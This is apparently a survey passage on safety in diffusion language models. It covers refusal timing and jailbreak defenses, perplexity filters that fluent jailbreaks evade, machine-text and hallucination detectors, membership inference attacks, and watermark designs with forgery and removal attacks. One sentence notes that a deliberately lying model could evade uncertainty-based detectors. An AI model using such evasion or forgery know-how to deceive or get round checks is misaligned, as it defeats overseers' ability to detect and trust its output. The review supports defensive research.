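On a left-to-right model, nobody could separate the two, because the first token written is the first token of the response. On a diffusion model, Wang and colleagues could. They fixed the sentence "I'm sorry, I can't help you." at one of five positions in a 128-token response before generation began, so that its timing was always the same and only its position varied. The table shows how often base models without safety training then gave an unsafe response:

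| Position of the refusal | LLaDA base | Dream base |
|---|---|---|
| No refusal added | 86.3% | 66.5% |
| 1st token | 7.7% | 10.9% |
| About the 16th | 16.6% | 24.6% |
| About the 32nd | 35.1% | 35.8% |
| About the 64th | 35.5% | 48.6% |
| About the 96th | 41.9% | 60.4% |

For LLaDA, a refusal generated early more than halves the rate of unsafe responses, even when it appears three quarters of the way through the response. Wang and colleagues call this *shallow-step alignment*. Position still makes a large difference, especially for Dream, where a refusal at the 96th token has very little effect.

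Another test varied the step at which a refusal word was made permanent if it was the top prediction at some position. Fixing the word helped most in the earliest steps, and the benefit was mostly gone by steps 16 to 32. This test is less clean than the first because the word's position can change along with the step.

In 98% of LLaDA's unsafe responses, a word from a list of refusal terms was the top prediction at some point near the beginning, but the sampler kept one in only 4.1% of cases. In safe responses, it kept one 98% of the time. The refusal signal lasted an average of 21 steps in safe responses and 7 in unsafe ones. The 98% figure for unsafe responses probably overstates how close they came to refusing, because the list for LLaDA includes ordinary words such as "but", "information" and "provide". Wang and colleagues filtered the list against coding prompts, where such words may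 be rarer than in general conversation.

RAEC (Refusal-Aware Early Commitment) is designed to act on early signs of refusal before they fade. It needs no training and monitors only the first eight positions during the first eight steps. If refusal words stay above a minimum probability for three steps in a row and remain more likely than words such as "sure" and "here", the sampler fixes the most likely refusal word in place. Li and colleagues' DiffuGuard adds randomness at this stage instead of choosing a refusal.

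RAEC's gains are modest. On one set of harmful requests, unsafe responses fell from 28.8% to 23.3% on LLaDA and from 10.0% to 5.3% on Dream, with maths scores almost unchanged. On another, LLaDA's rate rose slightly, from 1.3% to 1.6%. RAEC can only strengthen a refusal that is already among the model's candidate outputs. Its rates also can't be compared with A2D's, because the two teams measured very different starting rates for the same attack on the same LLaDA model and benchmark (40.5% and 82.9%).

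### Whether the two findings conflict

Most of the disagreement comes from comparing answers to different questions. Wang and colleagues measured where refusals occur in models that have already had safety training, while Xie and colleagues tested where additional training helps. Both can be right. Qi and colleagues, for example, found that safety was concentrated in the first tokens and then improved it by training on later ones.

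The two teams' observations of ordinary generation also agree. Xie and colleagues found that LLaDA fills in its responses roughly from left to right. If so, its early steps mostly fill the first positions, and refusal words should cluster in both.

The tests with fixed phrases gave opposite results. Wang and colleagues also tested a cooperative phrase, and its effect on the safety-trained LLaDA was strongest at the beginning and weakened towards the end, the reverse of what Xie and colleagues found. The results probably differ because of the wording. Xie and colleagues used phrases of agreement at the start and phrases that introduce a next step in the middle, so the phrase and the position changed together. Wang and colleagues used the same phrase at every position, which makes theirs the better test of position.

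Their phrase, however, was a natural opening and may have been less effective in the middle only because it didn't belong there. A decisive experiment would test both kinds of phrase at every position, with the same judge and response length. Until then, the claim that middle tokens are inherently more important for safety is poorly supported, though MOSA did outperform training on the initial tokens. Part of that advantage may come from cutting responses short at a useful point, which would make MOSA similar to A2D but narrower. Xie and colleagues didn't compare their window with training on all positions, and Jeung and colleagues didn't include MOSA among their baselines.

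A2D's approach looks like the safer choice for a developer because it doesn't depend on a particular generation order. MOSA's argument assumes that the model fills in its responses nearly from left to right, but a provider can change that order by using a different sampler. RAEC assumes that refusals appear in the first eight positions. A2D varies the positions and the amount of visible text during training, and Jeung and colleagues tested it with several generation orders.

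Intervening early in generation matters for masked diffusion models, whichever positions the intervention targets. Lee and colleagues tracked tokens whose activations looked harmful when LLaDA's sampler kept them. In successful jailbreaks, 80% of these tokens still looked harmful 32 steps later and 72% did after 96 steps, so later text usually did not neutralise them.

### DiffusionGemma and looped models

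A2D and RAEC would both need changes to work on DiffusionGemma. Because the model has no masks, A2D's training would have to replace parts of a harmful answer with random words and teach the model to turn those into end-of-text. A provider using RAEC would have to keep the refusal fixed, since later passes could otherwise overwrite it. In long responses, each new canvas begins with the earlier ones already fixed, so refusal training that works only when no text is visible would offer little protection from the second canvas onwards.

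Looped models still generate tokens in the fixed order that refusal training relies on. Lyu and colleagues' explanation therefore applies however many times the layers run, and recovery examples should work unchanged. A continuous-thought model adds vectors before the first written token, and a refusal loss on the text influences these vectors only indirectly, through their effect on the words that follow.

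## Detection from token probabilities

A2D's warning signal is the probability of a single token. Many older detectors use the probabilities of all the tokens in a text. They flag prompts that no person would write, essays that probably came from a machine, answers that are probably false, and documents that a model probably saw in training. An autoregressive model computes these probabilities in one pass, so the detectors often need very little compute.

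### Perplexity and odd prompts

The basic quantity is perplexity, which measures how unpredictable a text of $N$ tokens is to a model:

$$\mathrm{PPL}(x)=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(x^i\mid x^{<i})\right).$$

Three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9 have a joint probability of 0.09 and a perplexity of $0.09^{-1/3}\approx2.2$. The sequence is as unpredictable as a choice between about 2.2 equally likely tokens at each position. If the middle token had a probability of 0.0001 instead, the perplexity would be about 28.

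Some jailbreaks add a string of gibberish, found by an optimiser, that suppresses refusals. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) describes a filter that blocks a prompt if its perplexity is higher than that of any plain harmful request in a reference set. A second version checks windows of ten tokens, so that a long ordinary prompt can't dilute a short odd string. Both versions caught every prompt the optimiser produced. When attackers also optimised for low perplexity, the attack lost most of its strength. But filtering also flagged about one in ten harmless prompts.

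A perplexity filter does not stop jailbreaks written in fluent language. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) tested one on 3,000 records of such attacks, and it flagged none of them at any of five thresholds. 346 of the attacks succeeded.

The attacker writes the prompt, so the filter is equally accurate whether or not the model that answers is a diffusion model. But the filter may require more computation with a diffusion model. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) points out that a filter might need no extra computation, because the model calculates these probabilities anyway. LLaDA, a diffusion model, doesn't, so its provider would have to run a separate left-to-right model on every prompt, though it could be a small one.

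### Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars

Models mostly choose likely words, so a text with low perplexity may be machine-written. It may also be a person's account of a very predictable subject. Fast-DetectGPT corrects for this by comparing each token with the alternatives that the scoring model expected at the same position. In its simplest form, with one scoring model, the score is

$$d(x)=\frac{\sum_i\left[\log p(x^i\mid x^{<i})-\mu_i\right]}{\sqrt{\sum_i\sigma_i^2}},$$

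where $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i^2$ are the mean and variance of the log-probability if the scoring model chose the token at position $i$ itself. A high score suggests a machine.

Suppose the model gives "rain" a probability of 0.6, "snow" 0.3 and "ash" 0.1. The expected log-probability is −0.90. If the text has "rain", its log-probability is −0.51, which is 0.39 above expectation. If it has "ash", its log-probability is −2.30, which is 1.40 below expectation. Suppose that over 100 tokens the log-probability averages 0.1 above expectation, and the variance is 0.32 at each position. The score is then $10/\sqrt{32}\approx1.8$.

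Binoculars uses two closely related models. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) describes a set-up with Falcon-7B and its instruction-trained version. Binoculars compares the text's perplexity under one model with the cross-perplexity, which measures how unpredictable one model's predictions are to the other. If the perplexity is very low relative to the cross-perplexity, a machine probably wrote the text.

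Results vary a lot with the test. *Once a Response, Always a Response* (2026) reports an average AUROC of 0.71 for Fast-DetectGPT and 0.70 for Binoculars, slightly below the 0.75 for plain likelihood. *Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 0.95 on other test sets for a newer score, which caught 79.6% of machine-written texts at a false-positive rate of 5%. The method scores every token twice, once with all the preceding text and once with only the last few tokens, and checks whether the longer context helped more than expected under the model. In *Humanized but Still True?* (2026), which used harder material, neither of two perplexity-based detectors scored above 0.8 at separating human text from AI-styled rewrites by current models.

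### The scorer and the writer

This kind of detection involves one model that writes the text and another that scores it, and either can be a diffusion model. If the scoring model is one, the exact probabilities in the formulas above are no longer available. The formulas still work if only the writing model is one, because a left-to-right scorer can calculate the perplexity of any text. For example, Fast-DetectGPT can be run on LLaDA's output without changing the code.

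The threshold may be wrong for diffusion models, though, because developers calibrate these detectors on text from models that, like the scorer, predict each token from the ones before it. Diffusion could shift the scores in either direction. When a sampler fills several positions at once and produces a clash like "New Angeles", the second word is very unlikely given the first, which raises the perplexity and makes the text look more human. A sampler that keeps its most confident predictions may instead produce more stock phrases, which lower the perplexity.

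Tarım and Onan (2025), in *Can You Detect the Difference?*, found both patterns. They took 500 abstracts of scientific papers and had LLaMA 7B, an autoregressive model, and LLaDA 8B either rephrase each abstract or write a new one from the title. They then measured the average perplexity under GPT-2:

| Writer | Rephrased abstract | New abstract from the title |
|---|---|---|
| Human (original abstract) | 43.0 | 43.0 |
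| LLaMA | 18.4 | 25.3 |
| LLaDA | 44.6 | 17.3 |

A detector that flags anything below 30 would catch the typical LLaMA text in both tasks. It would also catch the typical LLaDA abstract but miss the typical LLaDA rephrasing.

Tarım and Onan conclude that diffusion text is harder to detect in both tasks, but their numbers support this only for rephrasing. LLaDA's new abstracts had the lowest perplexity and the least variation in sentence length, so they were further from human writing than LLaMA's on both measures. Even the rephrasing result may have little to do with diffusion, because LLaDA's versions shared much more wording with the originals than LLaMA's did, and text that keeps a person's phrases tends to have a similar perplexity.

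The study also contains no detection rates. Tarım and Onan write of high false-negative rates, but they used perplexity and other style measures as stand-ins for detectors and didn't run Fast-DetectGPT, Binoculars or any other existing detector on the full set. The two writing models differ in training as well as architecture, so a much better experiment would have DiffusionGemma write the same essays in both its left-to-right and diffusion modes. If Binoculars caught 90% of the left-to-right essays and 60% of the diffusion essays, the order of writing would be the likely reason.

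Some commercial detectors don't use token probabilities. According to Epoch AI, GPTZero relies on perplexity and how much it varies across a text, while Pangram is a trained neural classifier that doesn't use perplexity. In Epoch AI's test, Pangram flagged none of 495 human-written passages as AI-generated. Such a classifier has no formula that assumes left-to-right generation, and its developer could add text from diffusion models to the training data.

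### When the scorer is a diffusion model

A diffusion scorer can't give the exact probability of an arbitrary text in one pass, so detectors have to use an estimate of the ELBO. Vazhentsev, Smirnov and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Diffusion Models*, write the usual estimate as

$$u(x,y)=-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{L}{l_k}\sum_{i\in S_k}\log p_\theta(y^i\mid z_k,x).$$

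Nie and colleagues use this estimate for LLaDA, averaged over $K$ random maskings. Masking $k$ hides a random number $l_k$ of the response's $L$ tokens, at positions $S_k$, leaving the partly masked text $z_k$. A higher $u$ means a less likely response.

The result depends on which tokens happen to be hidden. In the "New York" example, a single sample gives 0 if it hides one word and 1.39 if it hides both. Only the average over many samples approaches the correct bound of 0.69.

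*Improving Reasoning for Diffusion Language Models via Group Diffusion Policy Optimization* (2025) attributes most of this noise to the random *number* of masks and much less to which tokens are masked. A scorer can reduce this noise by using fixed, well-spaced masking levels. *DiffScore* (2026), which uses a masked diffusion model to grade text, notes that the passes can run in parallel. However, $K$ samples still take $K$ times the computation of one.

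A scorer can compute a text's exact probability if the sampler follows a fixed rule for choosing which position to fill next. *DUEL* (2026) shows that the ELBO averages the log-probability over random orders. With a fixed rule, each text has only one possible order, so the scorer can follow it and multiply the token probabilities. For a sampler that fills one position at a time, scoring a 200-token text this way takes 200 passes instead of one. The resulting probability also applies only to that rule, which someone checking an essay from an unknown source can't know.

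DiffusionGemma has no mask token, so Vazhentsev and colleagues couldn't apply the masked estimate to it at all.

### Uncertainty and false statements

Language models sometimes state falsehoods fluently, which researchers call hallucination. A model's token probabilities can help detect hallucinations, because when a model makes up a date or name, it often gives alternatives nearly as much probability. The simplest detection scores are perplexity and the average entropy of the predictions.

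Both have trouble with paraphrase, because a model can be sure of a fact and unsure how to word it. *Semantic entropy* deals with this by sampling several answers, grouping those with the same meaning and calculating the entropy over the groups. If seven of ten answers name Canberra as Australia's capital and three name Sydney, the entropy is

$$-(0.7\ln0.7+0.3\ln0.3)\approx0.61,$$

however the answers are worded. If all ten agree, it is zero. This version just counts answers, so it works with any model. Other versions weight each answer by its probability, and a diffusion model can only estimate that.

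Vazhentsev and colleagues tested these scores on four diffusion models and eight datasets covering question answering, summarization and translation. They measured how much average answer quality improved when they discarded the most uncertain answers, on a scale where 0 is no better than discarding at random and 1 is perfect. On LLaDA-1.5, perplexity averaged 0.09 and semantic entropy 0.19. The best method that compared sampled answers without using probabilities averaged 0.36.

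Perplexity scored 0.34 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, but did poorly on the other seven datasets, where it ranged from −0.09 to 0.21. LLaDA answered the MMLU questions in a single step, so there was no generation order to misrepresent. This is good evidence that perplexity's mismatch with diffusion decoding causes much of its failure on the other datasets.

Sampling many answers works better but gives up the speed that makes diffusion attractive. A cheaper option is to record the probability of each token at the moment the sampler keeps it, and average the negative logs:

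$$u_{\text{commit}}=-\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\log p_\theta(y^i\mid z_{t_i},x).$$

Here $z_{t_i}$ is the canvas at the step when token $i$ became permanent. This estimate averaged 0.33 on LLaDA-1.5, compared with 0.26 for the masked estimate. It needs no extra passes because the model has already made these predictions. Vazhentsev and colleagues multiplied it by a measure of how much the draft's meaning changed during generation. The combined score came within a few per cent of the best sampling methods on LLaDA and added about a hundredth as much time.

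### Detectors that use the denoising trace

The record of drafts and probabilities from all the passes is called the denoising trace. TraceDet was the first hallucination detector to use it. It trains on answers labelled true or false and learns to pick out the few steps at which the entropy of the predictions is most informative. *DynHD* (2026) criticises it for pooling all the tokens, most of which are irrelevant to whether the answer is true, and for ignoring the trend between the steps it selects. DynHD instead looks for departures from the way the entropy is expected to change. *DeMTS* (2026) treats the whole trace as a set of linked time series.

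Weng, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *TRE*, get good results with no training. Their score counts only the tokens that the sampler reveals in each step, and gives later steps more weight:

$$\mathrm{TRE}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{t}{T}\sum_{i\in R_t}H_t(i),$$

where $R_t$ is the set of positions revealed in step $t$ and $H_t(i)$ is the entropy of the prediction there. In a 64-step run, a token with an entropy of 1.5 adds 1.5 to the score if the sampler reveals it in the last step, but only 0.375 in step 16.

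The table gives AUROC as a percentage on three sets of questions. LLaDA's individual results are from runs with 128 steps, but the averages also include runs with 64 steps.

| Detector | TriviaQA, LLaDA | HotpotQA, LLaDA | CommonsenseQA, LLaDA | Average, LLaDA | Average, Dream |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 50.4 | 49.3 | 65.6 | 54.9 | Not tested |
| Semantic entropy | 68.9 | 57.6 | 44.1 | 55.9 | 62.8 |
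| TraceDet | 73.9 | 66.1 | 77.2 | 72.0 | 80.8 |
| TRE | 82.2 | 85.6 | 79.0 | 82.7 | 81.1 |

Perplexity performed no better than chance on the first two datasets. TRE's lead over TraceDet was large on LLaDA but negligible on Dream, where TraceDet did better on CommonsenseQA.

Giving late steps more weight seems to matter little, although Weng and colleagues stress their importance. In their comparison, equal weights lowered the TriviaQA score only from 82.2 to 81.1 and didn't change the CommonsenseQA score. The choice of tokens mattered much more, since averaging the entropy of all tokens instead of the newly revealed ones gave 64.0 on TriviaQA. TRE sums entropy rather than averaging it over the tokens, so long answers tend to score higher, and some of its success may come from detecting rambling answers.

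These detectors find uncertainty, so they can miss false claims that a model makes confidently. A model that has learned a false claim thoroughly will generate it with low entropy, and a model that is deliberately lying may do the same. *Lost in Diffusion* (2026) lists errors specific to diffusion, including premature termination and incomplete denoising. An answer that stops too early may contain no uncertain tokens.

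A trace can also help identify which model produced a response. *Every Step Counts* (2025) describes building a statistical fingerprint of each diffusion model's decoding behaviour and attributing a response to the model whose fingerprint fits best, even among checkpoints of the same model. This method requires access to the trace, which a teacher with only a finished essay doesn't have.

### Was this text in the training data?

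Membership inference tests whether a text was in a model's training data. Attackers can use it to expose private records, and auditors can check whether a developer trained on material it shouldn't have. The usual test for a fine-tuned model compares the loss on the text with the loss under a reference model, ideally the same model before fine-tuning. If fine-tuning lowered the loss on this text more than on similar texts, it was probably in the training set.

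With left-to-right models, scoring a text takes one pass through each model and always gives the same result. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Diffusion Language Models*, found that with diffusion models the score depends heavily on which tokens are masked. They scored scientific texts with 100 random masks each. Changing the mask moved a text's score by about 0.10 (one standard deviation), while the average gap between texts inside and outside the training set was only 0.06. A score from a single mask is therefore weak evidence of whether a text was in the training set. Averaging over 25 independent masks would reduce the noise to about 0.02, but would take 50 passes instead of two.

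Simple averaging has another problem, which is that a few tokens with extreme losses can swamp the rest. Chen and colleagues designed an attack, SAMA, that takes votes instead:

1. It masks the text in several rounds, hiding more tokens each time.
2. In each round, it draws many small groups of about ten masked tokens.
3. A group votes for membership if the fine-tuned model predicts its tokens better than the reference model does.
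4. It combines the votes and gives more weight to rounds with few masks, whose signal is cleaner.

For a text outside the training set, about half the groups should indicate membership by chance. Across nine datasets, SAMA improved AUC by 30% in relative terms over the best existing attack.

*JUMP* (Jun and No, 2026) uses the reference model to find the positions where it is least confident and masks them together, because fine-tuning can change its predictions most there. On six kinds of text, this raised the average AUC over an earlier attack with many masks from 0.819 to 0.902 for LLaDA and from 0.851 to 0.942 for Dream. Without a reference model, JUMP reached only 0.609 for LLaDA and 0.638 for Dream. These attacks are therefore a serious risk when a developer releases a fine-tuned model whose base version is public, and a much smaller one otherwise.

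Chen and colleagues argue that the large number of possible masks makes diffusion models more exposed, because an attacker can test connections between words in both directions. That is plausible, but SAMA's gains are over other attacks on diffusion models. Showing that diffusion models leak more than left-to-right models would require fine-tuning both on the same texts and using the best attack on each.

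### Looped models

Looped models such as Ouro still provide exact token probabilities, because all the loops run before the model outputs an ordinary next-token distribution. Ouro can therefore serve as the scorer in any of the left-to-right formulas above, and a separate scorer can process Ouro's text like any other. The number of loops has to stay the same throughout a test, because the same token can have different probabilities with four loops and with eight. A membership test that used different loop counts for the fine-tuned and reference models would partly measure the effect of that difference.

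Token probabilities reveal less about a model's reasoning when the model doesn't write out its steps. When an ordinary model works through a long calculation in text, every intermediate result has its own probability, and a detector may find the step where the model had low confidence. If extra loops let the model skip the written steps, the detector loses those probabilities. Suppose the model then writes "42" with a probability of 0.98. This means that all other tokens shared the remaining 0.02 after the last loop, but it doesn't show whether the model did the calculation or copied the answer from a hint. A continuous-thought model such as Coconut has no token probabilities at all during the latent phase.

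Ouro's training makes a partial substitute for the denoising trace possible. Its loss applies to the prediction after each loop, so a provider could record four distributions for every token instead of one. If "17" were the most likely token after the second loop and "42" after the fourth, the record would show that the answer changed, which the final probability alone would not. A detector like TRE could then look for tokens that settled late. It would still have access only to the candidates for the next token, not to the computation that chose between them.

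## Watermarks that depend on preceding tokens

A watermark is a pattern that a provider deliberately adds to a model's text by nudging its choice of words, and that only someone with a secret key can check. Detectors such as Binoculars instead look for traces the model leaves by accident. Simons (2026) reports in *Anthropic reveals how Claude secretly watermarks AI-written text* that Google's Gemini uses a watermark called SynthID-Text and that Anthropic has based Claude's on the same method. Most text watermarks assume that the preceding tokens already exist when the model chooses the next one, which often isn't true of a diffusion model.

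### The green list

Kirchenbauer and colleagues introduced the best-known text watermark in 2023. As Wu, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *DMark*, describe it, the sampler chooses each token in three steps:

1. A hash function, which turns any input into a fixed but random-looking number, combines the secret key with the preceding token or the last few tokens.
2. That number determines a random split of the vocabulary. A share $\gamma$, often half, becomes the green list, and the rest becomes the red list.
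3. The sampler adds a constant $\delta$ to the score of every green token and then draws the next token as usual.

The list changes with the context, so "storm" may be green after "the" and red after "a". With $\delta=2$, the odds of drawing a green token are multiplied by $e^2\approx7.4$. If the green tokens together have half the probability, the chance of drawing one rises from 50% to 88%. But if a single red token has 99% of the probability, the chance of drawing a green one rises only from 1% to about 7%. Predictable text, such as computer code, therefore carries a weak watermark.

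To check a text, someone with the key recomputes the green list at every position and counts the green tokens. For a text of $n$ tokens, the test statistic is

$$z=\frac{\text{green tokens}-\gamma n}{\sqrt{\gamma(1-\gamma)n}}.$$

If a green list covers half the vocabulary, a 200-token text without a watermark should contain about 100 green tokens, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{50}\approx7.07$. If 140 are green, $z$ is 40/7.07, or about 5.7. A common threshold is 4, which requires at least 129 green tokens in a text of this length. About one in 30,000 unwatermarked texts would reach it if their tokens were independent. Watermarks are harder to detect in short texts. A 50-token text with the same 70% share of green tokens scores only 2.8.

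### When the preceding token is still masked

The sampler needs the preceding token when it draws the next one. The detector uses only the finished text and the key, so it works the same way regardless of the order in which the model filled the positions.

Wu and colleagues found that, with LLaDA's confidence-first order, only 67% of tokens had a predecessor in place when the sampler chose them. In a random order, the figure would be 50%. The simplest adaptation is to watermark only those tokens. In the 200-token example, 134 tokens would then have a 70% chance of being green and the other 66 would have a 50% chance, giving about 127 green tokens and a $z$ of 3.8, just below the threshold. In Wu and colleagues' experiments on two LLaDA models and Dream, this adaptation detected between 49.6% and 71.2% of 200-token watermarked texts at a false-positive rate of 1%.

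*Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues, 2025) gives good evidence that the generation order causes the problem. The simple adaptation did much worse than the paper's own watermark when the model filled positions at random, but almost as well when it filled them from left to right. A safety technique can thus depend on left-to-right order when a provider applies it but not when someone checks it, so here only the sampler needs to be fixed.

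An easy way to avoid the problem is to use one fixed green list for the whole text. The list doesn't depend on context, so it works with any generation order, but an attacker can work it out. In *TANGO*, Arabi, Weinberger and colleagues (2026) ranked tokens by how much more often they appeared in watermarked text than in ordinary text. With 100 texts, the ranking separated green from red tokens with an AUC of 0.81. They then generated text that favoured the recovered tokens, and the detector accepted every forgery. An attacker could use this to make defamatory text look as if a provider's model had written it.

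### Averaging over the missing neighbour

Gloaguen and colleagues keep the changing green list and the standard detector. When the preceding token is still masked, the sampler uses the model's predicted probabilities for it. With one token of context, the watermark changes the prediction $p_t$ at position $t$ to

$$q_t\;\propto\;p_t\,\exp\left(\delta\,G^{\top}p_{t-1}\right)\exp\left(\delta\,G\,p_{t+1}\right),$$

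where $G$ is a table with a 1 wherever the column's token is green after the row's token, and a 0 elsewhere.

The first exponential is the usual boost, averaged over the possible preceding tokens. Suppose the model assigns probability 0.7 to "the" and 0.3 to "a" as the preceding token, and "storm" is green only after "the". With $\delta=4$, the score of "storm" goes up by 0.7 × 4 = 2.8. Once "the" is in place, the boost is the full 4.

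The other exponential favours tokens that make the next token more likely to be green. If the next word is equally likely to be "hit" or "passed", and only "hit" is green after "storm", then "storm" gains another 0.5 × 4 = 2. Using both terms gave better detection than using either alone, with the same effect on quality.

This watermark reached 99% detection at a 1% false-positive rate on both LLaDA and Dream, while the simple adaptation reached 63% on LLaDA and 49% on Dream. At similar quality, about 50 tokens with this watermark were as detectable as 350 with the simple adaptation. Gloaguen and colleagues slightly understate the loss of quality when they call it minimal. LLaDA's average accuracy on six benchmarks dropped from 59.4% to 56.0%. Dream's accuracy hardly changed, but its average score from a GPT-4 judge fell from 8.45 to 7.76.

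Wu and colleagues' method, DMark, uses the single most likely candidate for a missing neighbour instead of an average. This prediction can be wrong. For example, if two masks precede "network", the model may predict "the" for the first but later write "deep" there, so the sampler will have used the wrong green list for the second. To compensate, DMark also favours tokens that would make the right-hand neighbour green when that neighbour is already known. Combining the two techniques raised detection to between 92.0% and 99.5%.

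### Using whichever neighbour exists

*LR-DWM* (Raban, Fetaya and Chechik, 2026) uses only the neighbouring tokens that are already there, without predictions. Its sampler hashes the left neighbour with one key and the right neighbour with another. Each hash gives a green list, and a token gets a boost of $\delta$ for each list it is on. A new detector scores each token 1 if it is on both lists, 0 if it is on one and −1 if it is on neither, then divides the total by its standard deviation.

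This detector checks each pair of adjacent tokens twice, once in each direction. The sampler can bias only the token it fills later, so one check carries a signal and the other is left to chance. A different generation order changes which check carries the signal, but not how many do, as long as the sampler doesn't fill both positions in the same pass. If the biased checks succeed 80% of the time and the others 50%, the average score is 0.3 per token. Over 300 tokens, the total is 90 with a standard deviation of about 12.2, which gives a $z$ of 7.3.

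DMark makes only one check per pair and can bias it from either side, so the same 80% success rate would give a $z$ of 10.4. To quickly find the tokens that would make a known neighbour green, DMark needs a table of every possible pair of tokens, which Raban and colleagues found nearly doubled peak GPU memory. LR-DWM used about as much time and memory as the unwatermarked model. Its weaker checks didn't seem to matter much in practice, since LLaDA's perplexity at a 99% detection rate was 3.32 with LR-DWM and 3.28 with DMark.

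Published tests disagree on how well LR-DWM survives edits. Raban and colleagues still caught 96.8% of texts after deleting 20% of the words. *TIDEmark* (Luxembourg, Tsur and Permuter, 2026) reports that after random deletions at the same rate, LR-DWM caught about 21%, even with a looser false-positive rate of 5%, while DMark caught 82.5% to 91.5%. A weaker watermark bias in the *TIDEmark* test could explain much of the gap between the two LR-DWM results, because Raban and colleagues chose a setting that caught every unedited text. The two tests also used different tasks. Until someone tests both methods at the same watermark strength, DMark has the better evidence of surviving edits.

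### Random numbers tied to positions

Bagchi, Bhimaraju and colleagues (2025), in *Watermarking Discrete Diffusion Language Models*, avoid neighbours altogether. At each position, the key and the position number generate a random number $r_v$ between 0 and 1 for every token $v$ in the vocabulary. If the model gives that token a probability of $p_v$, the sampler picks the token with the largest

$$r_v^{1/p_v}.$$

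Suppose "rain" has a probability of 0.6 and a random number of 0.5, and "snow" has 0.4 and 0.7. The results are about 0.32 and 0.41, so the sampler writes "snow". Over many draws of the random numbers, the sampler still chooses each token exactly as often as its probability requires. But the chosen token tends to have a high random number, so the detector averages $\ln\frac{1}{1-r}$ over the text. The average is about 1 for ordinary text, and Bagchi and colleagues set the threshold at 1.19. Because a position's random numbers are the same in every pass, the signal remains if the sampler masks a token and draws it again.

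On 1,000 LLaDA responses, the method caught 96.0% of watermarked texts and wrongly flagged 2.3% of others. Quality fell despite the mathematical guarantee. A GPT-4 judge's average score dropped from 8.33 to 7.60, compared with 8.04 for a carefully tuned green list that caught 94.0% of texts. The guarantee applies to fresh random numbers, but the method reuses a short cycle of them so that the detector can try every starting point. This protects the watermark if someone cuts off the beginning of a text. But if someone deletes a word halfway through, everything after it moves one place, and no single starting point fits both halves. Bagchi and colleagues leave such edits to future work.

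Other tests of this sampling rule were less favourable. In Luxembourg and colleagues' experiments on LLaDA, a version that tied the random numbers to token positions detected 79.5% of news summaries but only 27.0% of code completions at a 5% false-positive rate. Arabi and colleagues tied the random numbers to the preceding token and detected 15% of 128-token texts at a 1% false-positive rate. They suspect this is because LLaDA first fills the positions where its predictions are most certain, and the random numbers can rarely change a nearly certain choice.

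### A statistic of the whole text

Zhao (2026), in *Global Sketch-Based Watermarking for Diffusion Language Models*, proposes steering a summary of the entire response. A secret function assigns every token to a few numbered buckets, adding to some and subtracting from others. The totals, divided by the square root of the text's length, form a vector $h$ called a sketch. The key also contains a secret direction $u$, and the detector computes

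$$S=2\langle u,h\rangle-\lambda\lVert h\rVert^2.$$

The first part rewards agreement between the sketch and the secret direction, and the second stops the sampler from making the sketch as large as possible. The score is highest when $h$ equals $u/\lambda$.

During generation, the sampler estimates the final sketch by adding up the tokens already in place and the predicted probabilities for the masked positions. It then favours tokens that would move this estimate towards the target. If one bucket stands at 0.3 and its target is 0.5, the sampler raises the probability of tokens that add to the bucket, then lowers that probability if the bucket passes 0.5.

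A left-to-right model can't do this as easily, because it has no predictions for the rest of the response. The sketch also ignores word order, so rearranging whole sentences leaves the score unchanged as long as the tokens stay the same. Zhao proves limits on false positives and on how much a given number of edits can change the score, but reports no experiments. It is unknown how many texts the method would catch or how much it would reduce their quality.

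### Comparing the repairs

| Watermark | Tested on | Detection | Quality cost | Running cost | After editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gloaguen and colleagues | LLaDA (275 tokens on average), Dream (213) | 99% at 1% false positives | LLaDA judge score 8.95 → 8.43 | Slower than LR-DWM | Strong with up to 30% of words deleted or replaced; paraphrasing hurts more |
| Raban and colleagues (LR-DWM) | LLaDA and Dream, 300 tokens | 99% at 1% | Perplexity similar to DMark's | Close to no watermark | 90.9% with 30% of words deleted; 15.8% after paraphrasing |
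| Bagchi and colleagues | LLaDA, 1,000 responses | 96.0% at 2.3% | Judge score 8.33 → 7.60 | Little tuning; changes only how tokens are drawn | Survives cuts at the beginning |
| Zhao | Theory only | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured | Proven limit on the change in score |

Gloaguen and colleagues' method looks like the best-supported choice for a provider that wants to watermark a masked diffusion model and keep an existing green-list detector. LR-DWM is attractive where speed and memory matter more, but it needs its own detector, and doubts remain about how it handles edits.

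Resistance to forgery may also affect the choice of watermark. Arabi and colleagues' TANGO sorts the vocabulary into three "colours" and favours one of them at each position, depending on the colour of a token two places away. It caught 97% of unedited 128-token LLaDA texts at a 1% false-positive rate, and no forgery based on token frequencies passed. When an attacker counted pairs of tokens instead and used a strong enough bias, 55% of forgeries passed, compared with 98% against the fixed green list. TANGO is weaker against deletion, because removing a word breaks every pair that spans it. With 30% of words removed, it caught 68% of texts, while the fixed list caught 96%.

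Some designs put the signal in a pattern across positions or in the order of generation. *A Watermark for Order-Agnostic Language Models* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) builds detectable patterns into a sequence of keys and tests them on models including one that designs proteins. *dgMARK* (Hong and No, 2026) leaves the model's probabilities unchanged and steers which position the model fills next, preferring positions where a likely token already satisfies a secret rule. This is possible because the model can fill positions in any order, the same property that breaks the ordinary green list.

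### Models that revise their tokens

A model that overwrites tokens can erase a watermark after the sampler has applied it. If "storm" is green because it follows "the", and a later pass changes "the" to "a", the detector checks "storm" against a different green list. Luxembourg and colleagues therefore apply the watermark only when a block is complete. They save the probabilities the model last used to draw each token, then use them to redraw the whole block with the watermark before the model starts the next one.

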